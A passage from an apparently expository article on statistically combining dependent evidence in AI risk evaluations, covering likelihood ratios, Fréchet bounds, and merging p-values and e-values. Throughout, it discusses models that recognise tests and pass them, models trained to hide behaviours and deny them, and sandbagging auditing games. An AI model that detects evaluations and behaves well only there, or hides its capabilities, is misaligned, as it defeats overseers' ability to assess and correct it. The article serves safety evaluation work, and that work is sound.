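To compute a joint likelihood ratio from the network, the evaluator averages over the states of each shared cause:

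P(results | component) = sum over states of the cause of P(state | component) × P(results | state, component)

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) computes the exact posterior for reports that share sources by listing all 64 possible patterns of reports and summing out the sources. It then compares this posterior with the probability that a language model gives. A company that wants a language model to pool its evidence could check the model in the same way.

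### A suite of seven tests

The invented system from the previous section has a 50% chance of being capable of an attack and an independent 10% chance of having the propensity for one. With opportunity certain, the prior probability of danger is 5%. The company runs two capability tests, both positive, and five propensity tests, all clean.

The capability tests are the pair from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5. Both are positive for 72% of capable systems and 5.5% of others:

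joint LR for capability = 0.72 / 0.055 = 13.1

The prior odds of capability are even, so the posterior odds are 13.1 to 1 and the probability is 92.9%.

The propensity tests share a fault. Of the systems with the propensity, 30% recognise every test and pass it, which is the common-cause floor. Each test catches 80% of the rest and raises a false alarm on 10% of systems without the propensity, independently of the other tests. Then:

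P(five clean | propensity) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 0.3002

P(five clean | no propensity) = 0.9⁵ = 0.5905

joint LR for propensity = 0.3002 / 0.5905 = 0.51

The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 0.0565, so the probability of the propensity falls from 10% to 5.3%. Each test in this example depends on only one component, and the components were independent to begin with, so the evaluator can multiply:

P(danger) = 0.929 × 0.0535 = 5.0%

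The seven results leave the probability of danger almost unchanged. The capability results alone would have raised it to 9.3%, but the clean propensity results bring it back down.

Treating all seven tests as independent would make the probability of danger too low by a factor of more than 800. The two capability results would have a combined likelihood ratio of 64, making capability 98.5% probable. The five clean results would have a combined ratio of (0.2/0.9)⁵, or 0.0005, making the propensity 0.006% probable. The probability of danger would then be about 0.006%. Using the true average miss rate of 44% for each propensity test, but still assuming independence, would raise it to 0.29%.

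Sometimes a shared cause connects the two groups of tests. More capable systems may be better at recognising tests, for example. Suppose the floor is 0.5 among capable systems and 0.1 among others, so that it still averages 0.3. The evaluator can no longer update the components separately, and has to go through the four kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Prior | P(two positives) | P(five clean) | Product |
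|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, with the propensity | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.500 | 0.0180 |
| Capable, without it | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.590 | 0.1913 |
| Not capable, with the propensity | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.0003 |
| Not capable, without it | 0.45 | 0.055 | 0.590 | 0.0146 |

The products add up to 0.2242, and the top row is 8.0% of that. So the same results now raise the probability of danger from 5% to 8%, even though five of the seven tests came back clean.

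### Which inputs matter most

The answer is very sensitive to the floor. This table goes back to a floor that is the same for capable and incapable systems:

| Floor | LR of five clean results | Probability of propensity | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.94% | 0.87% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
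| 0.5 | 0.85 | 8.6% | 8.0% |

The first percentage point of the fault rate raises the probability of danger the most. If the fault affects one in a hundred systems with the propensity, danger is about 30 times as probable as it would be without the fault.

An evaluator who is unsure of the floor should use its average value rather than its most likely value, because the probability of five clean results increases linearly with the floor. Suppose the evaluator sees a 90% chance that there is no shared fault and a 10% chance of one that lets every system with the propensity pass. The average floor is then 0.1, and the probability of danger is 1.7%, about 300 times the result from using the most likely floor, 0.

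With the floor at 0.3, the propensity tests' sensitivity hardly matters. Changing it from 0.5 to 1 for the systems without the fault lowers the probability of danger from 5.3% to 5.0%. Dependence between false alarms matters somewhat more. If all five tests raised false alarms on the same harmless systems, 90% of harmless systems would pass all five instead of 59%, and the probability of danger would be 3.3%. The prior for propensity matters a great deal. Raising it from 2% to 30% raises the probability of danger from 1.0% to 17%.

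### Estimating error rates and dependence

An evaluator with enough systems of known status could estimate the dependence from data. The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the log odds of danger as a weighted sum of the test results and fits all the weights together. If two tests largely repeat each other, the regression splits the weight between them.

David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones proposed a version in 1984 that keeps the likelihood ratios visible. It starts with each test's ordinary log likelihood ratio, Good's weight of evidence, and uses regression to find how much to shrink it:

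log odds = α + β₁ × log LR₁ + β₂ × log LR₂ + …

If the tests are conditionally independent, every β is 1. A β below 1 means other tests already supply part of that test's evidence.

*Comparison of predictive models for hepatitis C co-infection among HIV patients* (Buyze, De Weggheleire and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 3,045 patients in Cambodia, 106 of whom had hepatitis C. Three of its indicators clearly overlap: a low platelet count, a high level of the liver enzyme AST, and a high ratio of AST to platelets.

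| Indicator | LR before adjustment | LR after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Low platelet count | 3.46 | 1.69 |
| High AST | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| High AST-to-platelet ratio | 3.88 | 2.42 |
| All three multiplied | 29.7 | 6.1 |

The ratio for having a partner or household member with liver disease rose instead, from 3.21 to 3.62. A rule that shrank every ratio by the same amount would have wrongly lowered it.

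Buyze and colleagues point out that the method ignores interactions between indicators and shrinks positive and negative results by the same β. For the pair of capability tests, going from no positives to one should change the log odds by 71% of what independence implies, but going from one positive to two should change them by only 56%. A single β can't fit both, though a value between 0.56 and 0.71 would be far better than 1. In the Cambodian data, the shrunken ratios ranked patients better than ordinary logistic regression did, but the regression fitted the probabilities better.

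Drawing the full network can also help, but the gain can be small. *A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (2013) tested a causal network on 100 cases of appendicitis and 100 of nonspecific abdominal pain. The network's calibration score was 0.0735, compared with 0.0785 for a model that assumed independence.

Unlike these methods, latent class analysis doesn't require knowing who has the disease. It treats the true state as a hidden variable and estimates the error rates from the pattern of agreement among tests. With n yes-or-no tests, there are 2ⁿ − 1 independent counts to fit. Under conditional independence there are 2n + 1 unknowns, so three tests are just enough. Adding a covariance for every pair of tests in both groups adds n(n − 1) unknowns, and then even four tests are too few. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) describe this shortage of data in *An Iterative,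 Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* and develop an algorithm to limit the number of parameters. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones depend on one another.

Latent class analysis has a worse problem for AI than the shortage of counts. It groups systems that get similar results, and a dangerous system that passes every test looks much like a safe one. In the example, 10% of systems have the propensity, including 3% that have it and pass everything. An analysis with two classes would probably put that 3% in with the harmless systems. It would then estimate that 7% of systems have the propensity and that each test catches 80% of them, when each test catches only 56% of the systems that have it. The estimates would omit the floor no matter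 how many systems the company tested.

### Models built to misbehave

No developer has a group of frontier models known to be dangerous, so researchers train models to misbehave and check whether auditors notice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, all made from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was also trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

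The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best additional tool, which has another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 22.2% for the hardest type of target to 51.3% for the easiest.

These figures estimate sensitivity only. Every target had a planted behaviour, so we can't estimate a false-positive rate or calculate a likelihood ratio for a positive finding. But sensitivity limits how reassuring a clean audit can be, because LR− is never less than 1 minus the sensitivity. One clean audit could lower a 10% prior to 4.5% at best if sensitivity is 58%, and only to about 8% if it is 22.2%.

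The results also suggest how a floor can arise. Using chat alone, the investigator found one behaviour, excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs on one type of target. Suppose half of all misaligned models were as easy to catch as the first and half as hard as the second. A single audit would catch 50% of them. Five audits would miss 36%, nearly all of them the hard ones, whereas treating the audits as independent would predict 3%. A different tool might do better than more repeats, since two others found the scepticism about regulation in 15 of 16 runs.

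To estimate specificity, an audit needs harmless models as well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models that hid their capabilities and some harmless ones that merely had odd habits, like overusing double negatives. Another team tried to tell them apart. It misclassified most of them, and in the first phase it flagged every harmless model. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, the result is a reason not to assume a specificity of 0.9 for a test that nobody has tried on strange but harmless models.

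*CleanScore* (2026) measured how often an audit misses leaked benchmark questions by training models on 100 of the audited questions and leaving out another 100, so each model supplied both kinds of case. Evaluators could do something similar for propensity by planting a behaviour that appears only in some situations, then running the audit both in those situations and in others.

Deliberately built models are an awkward reference group because nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to catch than models that develop similar problems unintentionally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves traces, which may make their models easier to audit than one whose misalignment developed more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to fool auditors, which may make them harder to catch than models that learned to hide capabilities by accident. It seems best to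 use such studies to set a range for the floor, and to distrust any value near zero while auditors still miss so many planted behaviours.

Researchers could get more out of the models they already have by publishing each test's result on each model, not just averages. Those results provide the joint counts needed to calculate covariances between tests. According to *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, published medical studies often omit these counts too.

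When data are scarce, expert judgment can supply the starting weights. *Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia* took weights based on experts' judgments of 36 written cases and updated them with data from a group of Swiss patients. One method multiplied all the weights by a single shrinkage factor. Another used the experts' weights as the prior in a Bayesian regression, so that the real cases gradually overrode them. An AI evaluator could begin the same way, but would have few real cases for updating the weights.

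### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

Some researchers skip likelihood ratios and ask experts directly what a test result implies. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has gained access to a large company's systems tries to develop and install malware. They showed experts tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI system could solve.

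The chance was 25% without AI, 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changed, the whole attack would be 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed with such a model as without AI. But only seven experts answered every question. The researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misread the question, and the remaining experts disagreed widely.

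A successor paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), extends this to whole attacks. It estimates how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. It combines the steps in a Bayesian network and runs the network many times with inputs drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a distribution of outcomes instead of one figure. For each input, it uses the benchmark with the most relevant tasks. This avoids counting several similar benchmarks for the same step, but it discards any information the others could have added.

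The method allows for shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, which can be a parent of several steps. The cyber example left such refinements out for simplicity. That could be a serious omission, because skill helps at every step, so multiplying the steps' average chances of success understates the risk.

### Quantified safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a probability on part of one, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. They assigned illustrative probabilities to the three smaller claims it rested on: 60% for detecting the attack, 90% for revising the safety case and 80% for shutting the model down. They also assigned probabilities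 to the assumptions connecting the claims.

Multiplying the probabilities of the seven parts gave a confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 1, gave 0. To reach 95% by either method, each part would need a probability of about 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues object that the parts are not independent, since the same budget and staff may affect all three. If the dependence is positive, though, multiplying understates the company's case here. The cautious method gives a valid lower limit however the parts depend on each other.

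Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because each added part lowers the total, as with Carlsmith's premises. The framework that Barrett and colleagues used allows manual adjustments for this, but outsiders would find it hard to trust an adjustment chosen by the company making the case.

### Overall judgments in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards and risk reports mostly express their conclusions in words. The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model's uses, its apparent goals and the safeguards, then rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". The report for Claude Mythos Preview considers six named pathways to harm, then gives one overall assessment. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

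Sometimes developers judge a model's risk by comparing it with a model they have already rated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as very low risk, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is efficient, but any mistake in the rating of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, so the two very low ratings are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

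Pathways within a single report also often share support. METR (2026) describes four general claims in the Opus 4.6 report that count against every pathway. One is that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals. In a network, each of the four claims would be a parent of all the pathways, much like the claim about covert capabilities in the August report.

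Verbal ratings are hard to combine. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the factors to be multiplied in the August 2026 risk report have ratings from "very low" to "high", and one has no rating. "Low" times "somewhat low" has no defined value. Readers also can't easily tell when a rating is wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of one system card from "low" to "very low", and a reader would have found either rating plausible.

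A single rating can also hide components moving in opposite directions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true. For example, if the probability of a dangerous propensity fell from 10% to 5% while the probability of capability rose from 30% to 90%, the probability of danger would rise from 3% to 4.5%.

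Outside reviewers can still challenge a verbal conclusion, but they have to dispute its reasoning because there is no calculation to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. It also objects that the argument leaves out the chance that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

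### The case against a single number

The main objection to a single probability is that it looks more precise than its inputs. In the suite of seven tests, changing only the prior for propensity moved the answer between 1% and 17%. Barrett and colleagues report that the framework's inventors doubt whether reliable absolute probabilities are often achievable, and add that nobody can put a convincing probability on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. People may also repeat a number without the assumptions behind it, as they did with the 1 in 73 million figure in the Clark case.

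There was a similar argument in medicine decades ago, when many builders of diagnostic software rejected formal probability. Spiegelhalter (1987) replied in *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine* that a careful probabilistic approach could meet many of their practical demands. Writing about AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that a model's prediction of a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" damage.

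A reviewer who declines to give a number still relies on the same assumptions. Suppose the reviewer accepts the same priors and error rates and concludes from the seven results, without any calculation, that the probability of danger is below 0.1%. That conclusion holds only if the floor is below about 0.5%, meaning that fewer than one in 180 systems with the propensity could evade the whole suite. The reviewer may never have considered that figure and would probably find it hard to defend. The objection about precision is a good reason to publish a range and the inputs behind it, but a verbal rating depends on the same inputs and gives readers no way to check them.

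## Combining evidence when the dependence is unknown

To get a posterior for the suite of seven tests, the evaluator needed a number for how strongly the tests depend on one another. Often that number is unknown, but an evaluator who knows each test's own error rates can still calculate bounds on the joint likelihood ratio.

### Fréchet bounds

Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, they must also overlap by at least the excess. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

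p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is 0. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, though they were implicit in George Boole's earlier work.

In the basic invented example, each test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The share of systems that both tests flag must then be between 60% and 80% for dangerous systems, and between 0% and 10% for safe ones. The joint likelihood ratio for two positives is therefore at least 0.60/0.10 = 6. It has no upper limit, because the two tests might never flag the same safe system.

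| Number of tests | Lowest possible joint LR, all positive | Product of separate LRs, all positive | Highest possible joint LR, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 512 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 4,096 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 32,768 | 0.40 |

Three positives guarantee less evidence of danger than one positive does, because each new test might miss a different group of dangerous systems. In the worst case for two tests, of the systems that A flags, B flags every safe one but only 75% of the dangerous ones. The second positive then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which is slight evidence that the system is safe. With five tests, each could miss a different fifth of the dangerous systems. No dangerous system would then be flagged by all five, so five positives would prove that a system was safe.

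Real tests are unlikely to behave like that. If an evaluator assumes that, in both groups, the tests agree at least as often as independent tests would, the joint likelihood ratio for two positives lies between 6.4 and 80. A 1% prior probability of danger then rises to between 6% and 45%, which is still a wide range.

Measuring how often harmless models trigger both tests narrows the range a lot. Suppose trials show that 3% of them do. The joint ratio must then be between 0.60/0.03 = 20 and 0.80/0.03 = 26.7, so the probability of danger is between 17% and 21%. Harmless models are much easier to find than dangerous ones, so a company could run these trials, provided that its collection includes harmless models with odd habits.

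The same bounds apply to the components of danger. If a system has a 50% chance of being capable of an attack and a 10% chance of having the propensity, the chance that it has both is between 0 and 10%. If the two were independent, it would be 5%.

### Merging p-values

Fréchet bounds require each test's sensitivity, which is usually the hardest figure to get. P-values don't require it, because they depend only on how the tests behave when the null hypothesis, the one a test tries to reject, is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the system is safe. If that is true, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t.

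Suppose three evaluations give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10. Statisticians have many rules for merging these into one.

| Rule | Merged p-value | Merged p-value if all three were 0.01 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | Exact if the tests are independent |
| Harmonic mean, read directly | 0.022 | 0.010 | Approximate, best for small values |
| Cauchy combination | 0.022 | 0.010 | Approximate, best for small values |
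| Bonferroni (3 × the smallest) | 0.030 | 0.030 | Valid under any dependence |
| 2.5 × the harmonic mean | 0.056 | 0.025 | Valid under any dependence |
| e × the geometric mean | 0.093 | 0.027 | Valid under any dependence |
| 2 × the average | 0.10 | 0.020 | Valid under any dependence |

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and then corrects for the fact that the product is not itself a p-value. Treating the product as a p-value was the mistake in the Lucia de Berk case. The method computes −2 ln(p₁ × p₂ × p₃), which is 20.3 here, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. If the three evaluations were copies of one test with a p-value of 0.01, the correct combined p-value would be 0.01, but Fisher's method would give one about 90 times smaller.

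The Bonferroni rule works because the chance that at least one of three p-values falls below t/3 is at most three times t/3, or t, however the p-values depend on each other. In *Combining p-values via averaging*, Vovk and Wang (2012) derive the multipliers that turn averages of p-values into valid p-values. Twice the arithmetic mean is always valid, and in general no smaller factor works. A factor of e (about 2.72) is enough for the geometric mean, and the harmonic mean of three p-values needs a factor of 2.5.

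Fisher's method and the geometric mean use the same information, since both depend only on the product of the p-values, as *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) points out. The gap between 0.0025 and 0.093 therefore comes entirely from not assuming independence.

Two popular rules are meant to avoid most of that penalty. *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, 2019) shows that the harmonic mean of the p-values is itself approximately a valid p-value when it is small. Without correction it rejects slightly too often, so with ten tests and a 5% error rate, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.040. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (2020) explains that thresholds of this kind come from a theorem that formally assumes independence, though they tolerate some dependence. Vovk and Wang's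 factor of 2.5 covers the worst-case dependence.

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, convert each p-value to tan((0.5 − p) × π), which follows a Cauchy distribution under the null hypothesis, and average the results. The Cauchy distribution is symmetric, with very heavy tails. The average of several Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them if the variables are independent or identical. The test is therefore exact in both cases, and Liu and Xie prove that correlations between these extremes hardly affect the tail of the average's distribution.

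Their proof assumes that every pair of underlying scores is jointly normal, and the approximation becomes exact only as the p-values approach zero. Pass-or-fail grades from an AI judge don't obviously meet the first condition, which the table's rules that hold under any dependence don't require.

Which of those rules is best depends on the evidence. *Testing with p*-values* (2020) notes that doubling the average often detects less than the Bonferroni rule unless the p-values are very highly correlated, which is consistent with the table. *MATCH* (2026) merged 20 p-values in a simulation and found that the Cauchy combination detected the most, followed by the Bonferroni-type rule and then the harmonic mean. Error rates stayed close to their intended level in those settings, but a simulation can't cover every kind of dependence.

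Evaluators can do somewhat better if the p-values are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Repeated runs of one evaluation with different random seeds would be exchangeable. *Combining exchangeable P-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2025) shows that exchangeability allows a strict improvement on essentially all the existing rules for arbitrary dependence. Randomizing the decision also allows a strict improvement, but regulators might reasonably object to a safety verdict that could change with another random draw.

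### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe it as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler who stakes $1 can't expect to profit if the null hypothesis is true, so turning the dollar into $20 is evidence against it.

A likelihood ratio is an e-value if its denominator comes from a simple null hypothesis, one that fixes the probability of every result. As Turing found, its average under that hypothesis is 1:

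sum over results of P(result | null) × P(result | alternative) / P(result | null) = sum over results of P(result | alternative) = 1

If the alternative allows results that the null hypothesis rules out, the sum is below 1, which is also acceptable.

"This system is safe" is not a simple hypothesis, however, because safe systems can fail the tests at different rates. In an earlier example, one safe system in ten often discussed malware and failed each test 74% of the time. For those systems, the likelihood ratio averages about 6. The ratio of 8 is a valid e-value for a system drawn at random from the safe ones, but not for every kind of safe system. To cover the kind that discusses malware, the evaluator would have to use 74% as the denominator, and a positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of only 0.80/0.74 = 1.08.

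E-values also limit how often someone wrongly rejects the null hypothesis. If they reject it only when the e-value is 20 or more, they will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The average e-value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and values of 20 or more would push it above 1 if they occurred more often than that.

### When to average and when to multiply

The average of several e-values is always an e-value. The proof takes one line, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms depend on one another:

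E[(E₁ + E₂ + E₃)/3] = (E[E₁] + E[E₂] + E[E₃])/3 ≤ (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1

Weighted averages work too, if the evaluator fixes the weights before seeing the data. Three likelihood ratios of 8 average to 8 but multiply to 512. If the three tests are copies of one another, a safe system gets the 512 one time in ten, so the product averages about 51 for safe systems, whereas a valid e-value can average at most 1.

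Products are valid if the e-values are independent. A weaker condition is also enough, which is that each e-value averages at most 1 given the earlier ones. Vovk and Wang call such e-values sequential. For two of them:

E[E₁ × E₂] = E[E₁ × E(E₂ | E₁)] ≤ E[E₁] ≤ 1

Running tests one after another does not make their e-values sequential. In the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.5, test B flags 55% of the safe systems that A has flagged. For those systems, B's published ratio averages 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 4.5, far above the limit of 1 for sequential e-values. The evaluator has to use B's conditional ratio of 1.64 instead, as in the chain rule.

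When the condition does hold, an evaluator can update the product after every test, design the next test in light of the results so far, and stop at any time, as Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%. This follows from Ville's inequality, which extends the argument about large e-values to a whole sequence.

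Vovk and Wang proved that, under arbitrary dependence, no valid rule improves on averaging if it treats all the e-values alike and never decreases when an e-value rises. Whenever such a rule gives a result above 1, the plain average is at least as large. For example, suppose a rule merged three e-values of 8 into 10. If three tests all give 8 with probability 1/8 under the null hypothesis, and otherwise all give 0, each e-value has an expected value of 1 and is valid. But the merged value has an expected value of at least 10/8 = 1.25, so the rule is invalid.

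Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, removed the requirement to treat all the e-values alike. Every valid rule F then satisfies:

F(e₁, …, eₙ) ≤ 1 + w₁(e₁ − 1) + … + wₙ(eₙ − 1)

Here the weights w are at least 0 and add up to at most 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1. Clerico (2025), in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*, replaced Wang's technical proof with a short one and showed that the result also holds for rules that sometimes decrease when an e-value rises. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) showed that a rule that merges dependent e-values also works on several running totals of evidence that an evaluator tracks together and can stop at any time.

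### A case from cosmology

Astronomers face this problem with data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. Its second data release contains the observations from the first, reprocessed along with new ones. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that dark energy is constant over time, using only public data, which do not show how the errors in the two releases are correlated.

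The first release gave an e-value of 1.05 and the second 33.97. The second alone passes the threshold of 20, but the average of the two, 17.51, does not. Kim and his coauthors also tried to calculate an exact combination that counts each observation once. Without a model of the dependence, the result could take any value. Under different plausible models, it ranged from 16.2 to 64.7.

Averaging gave a definite answer where the exact method could not, but it also halved the evidence from the second release because the first was nearly uninformative. The weights have to be set in advance because an analyst might otherwise be tempted to report the second release alone. The three researchers acknowledge that they had not set theirs before the second release came out, and they have now fixed weights for the third. The choice of alternative hypothesis mattered even more than the merging rule, with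 the e-value for the second release ranging from 4.81 to 297 across seven alternatives.

### Which hypothesis should be the null?

A 5% limit on errors applies only to wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. If the null is "safe", at most 5% of safe systems will set off a false alarm, but any number of dangerous ones might go undetected. A company that finds no significant evidence of danger has not shown that its model is safe, since weak tests would have given the same result.

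To limit false reassurance, the company should make "dangerous" the null hypothesis and require evidence against it. This inverts each likelihood ratio, so a clean result has an e-value of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 and a positive result has an e-value of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. For dangerous systems, the average e-value is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1, as required.

The e-values from three clean results have an average of 4.5 and a product of 91. Suppose the company releases a model only if the merged e-value is at least 20. If it multiplies, two clean results are enough, since 4.5 × 4.5 is just over 20. But if the two tests miss the same dangerous systems, 20% of dangerous systems will pass, four times the 5% that the threshold is meant to allow. If the company averages, no number of these tests will be enough, because an average can't exceed its largest member. The company would need a test that misses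 at most 4.5% of dangerous systems, which is a strict but sensible requirement when nobody knows how the tests' misses overlap.

Statisticians who want to show that an effect is negligible use equivalence testing, which reverses the usual null hypothesis and assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) expresses the evidence as e-values for a range of margins. Analysts can average e-values under any dependence, or multiply them if they are independent.

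A simple version for an evaluation with many runs could take as its null hypothesis that the model misbehaves in at least 1% of runs. Each clean run gets an e-value of 1/0.99, and any run with misbehaviour gets an e-value of 0. If the runs use the same scenario with fresh random samples, the e-values can be multiplied, and 299 clean runs in a row bring the product above 20. But if the model recognises the scenario as a test, these runs don't show how it behaves in real use.

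### Why a merged e-value gives no posterior

Multiplying the prior odds by a merged e-value doesn't generally give the posterior odds. An e-value only has to have an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. That condition doesn't depend on how often dangerous systems produce the observed pattern of results, which is needed to calculate a posterior. For three positives in the basic example, averaging gives a merged e-value of 8, but the joint likelihood ratio would be 512 under independence, and the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 4 upwards.

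An average of likelihood ratios is the joint likelihood ratio for a hypothesis whose posterior probability few evaluators would want. Under this hypothesis, danger affects only one test, picked at random, and the other tests behave as they would for a safe system that got the same result on that test.

Treating the 5% error limit as the posterior probability that a flagged system is safe would be the prosecutor's fallacy. With a 1% prior, 99,000 of 100,000 systems are safe, and up to 4,950 of those could reach an e-value of 20. Even if all 1,000 dangerous systems reached 20, 83% of the systems above the threshold could be safe. An evaluator who needs a posterior without assuming anything about dependence should use the Fréchet bounds. After three positives, these bounds guarantee only that the probability of danger is at least 3.9%.

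### The price of protection

Engineers have a similar method for combining estimates from several sensors, called covariance intersection. Two tracking stations may have exchanged data earlier, so their errors could be correlated in ways that neither has recorded. If the errors were independent, the engineer would add the stations' precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead:

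combined precision = w × precision₁ + (1 − w) × precision₂

The engineer chooses w between 0 and 1. If each station's stated variance is correct, the variance calculated for the combined estimate is never smaller than its true variance, whatever the correlation. For a single quantity, though, the best choice is to put all the weight on the more precise station, so the other contributes nothing.

The method is useful when the stations are good at different things. Suppose one station locates an aircraft with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined precision in each direction is (1 + 1/9)/2, so the variance is 1.8. If the errors were independent, the variance would be 0.9. The engineer gives up half the precision but still gets a far better position overall than either station provides alone.

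*Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) studies a more general version, in which each source reports how plausible every possible value is. As with p-values, if the sources are exchangeable, the combined result can be at least as precise as the one for arbitrary dependence.

Averaging e-values can lose much more than half the evidence. In one of Vovk and Wang's simulations, each observation comes from a normal distribution whose mean is a tenth of a standard deviation away from the mean under the null hypothesis. A single observation provides almost no evidence, with an e-value that averages 1.01 if the alternative is true. After 10,000 independent observations, the average of the e-values is still about 1.01, while their product is typically around 10²¹.

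When a few tests are strongly dependent, averaging their likelihood ratios produces a much smaller error than multiplying them can. If the three tests in the basic example have a correlation of 0.5, as in the table for the two-of-three rule, the joint likelihood ratio for three positives is about 17. The average, 8, is about half of that, while the product, 512, is about 29 times too large.

Evaluators can also combine averaging with multiplication. Suppose two graders each score three tests, and the graders' false alarms are independent. The evaluator can average the e-values for each grader and multiply the two averages. If all six tests are positive, each with an e-value of 8, the result is 8 × 8 = 64, compared with 8 from averaging all six and about 262,000 from multiplying them.

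This is a reasonable way to test the null hypothesis that a system is safe, because the graders are a likely source of shared false alarms. It is much riskier when the null hypothesis is that the system is dangerous, because a model that recognises tests could pass those in both groups. When the results are clean, the evaluator should also average across the groups, unless there is good evidence that the model can't tell it is being tested.

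## Pooling the judgments of several assessors

Outside reviewers usually report a conclusion, such as "we put the probability of danger at 10%", without giving a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. That 10% combines the reviewer's prior with all the evidence the reviewer saw, some of which other reviewers may have seen too. An analyst combining several such figures has to separate these parts first.

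### Two assessors who both say 10%

Suppose two assessors each start with a 1% prior and, after studying a system, each put the probability of danger at 10%. Their odds have gone from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9, so the evidence that each one saw has a likelihood ratio of:

(1/9) / (1/99) = 11

If they studied separate evidence, conditionally independent given the system's true state, the ratios multiply:

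pooled odds = 1/99 × 11 × 11 = 121/99

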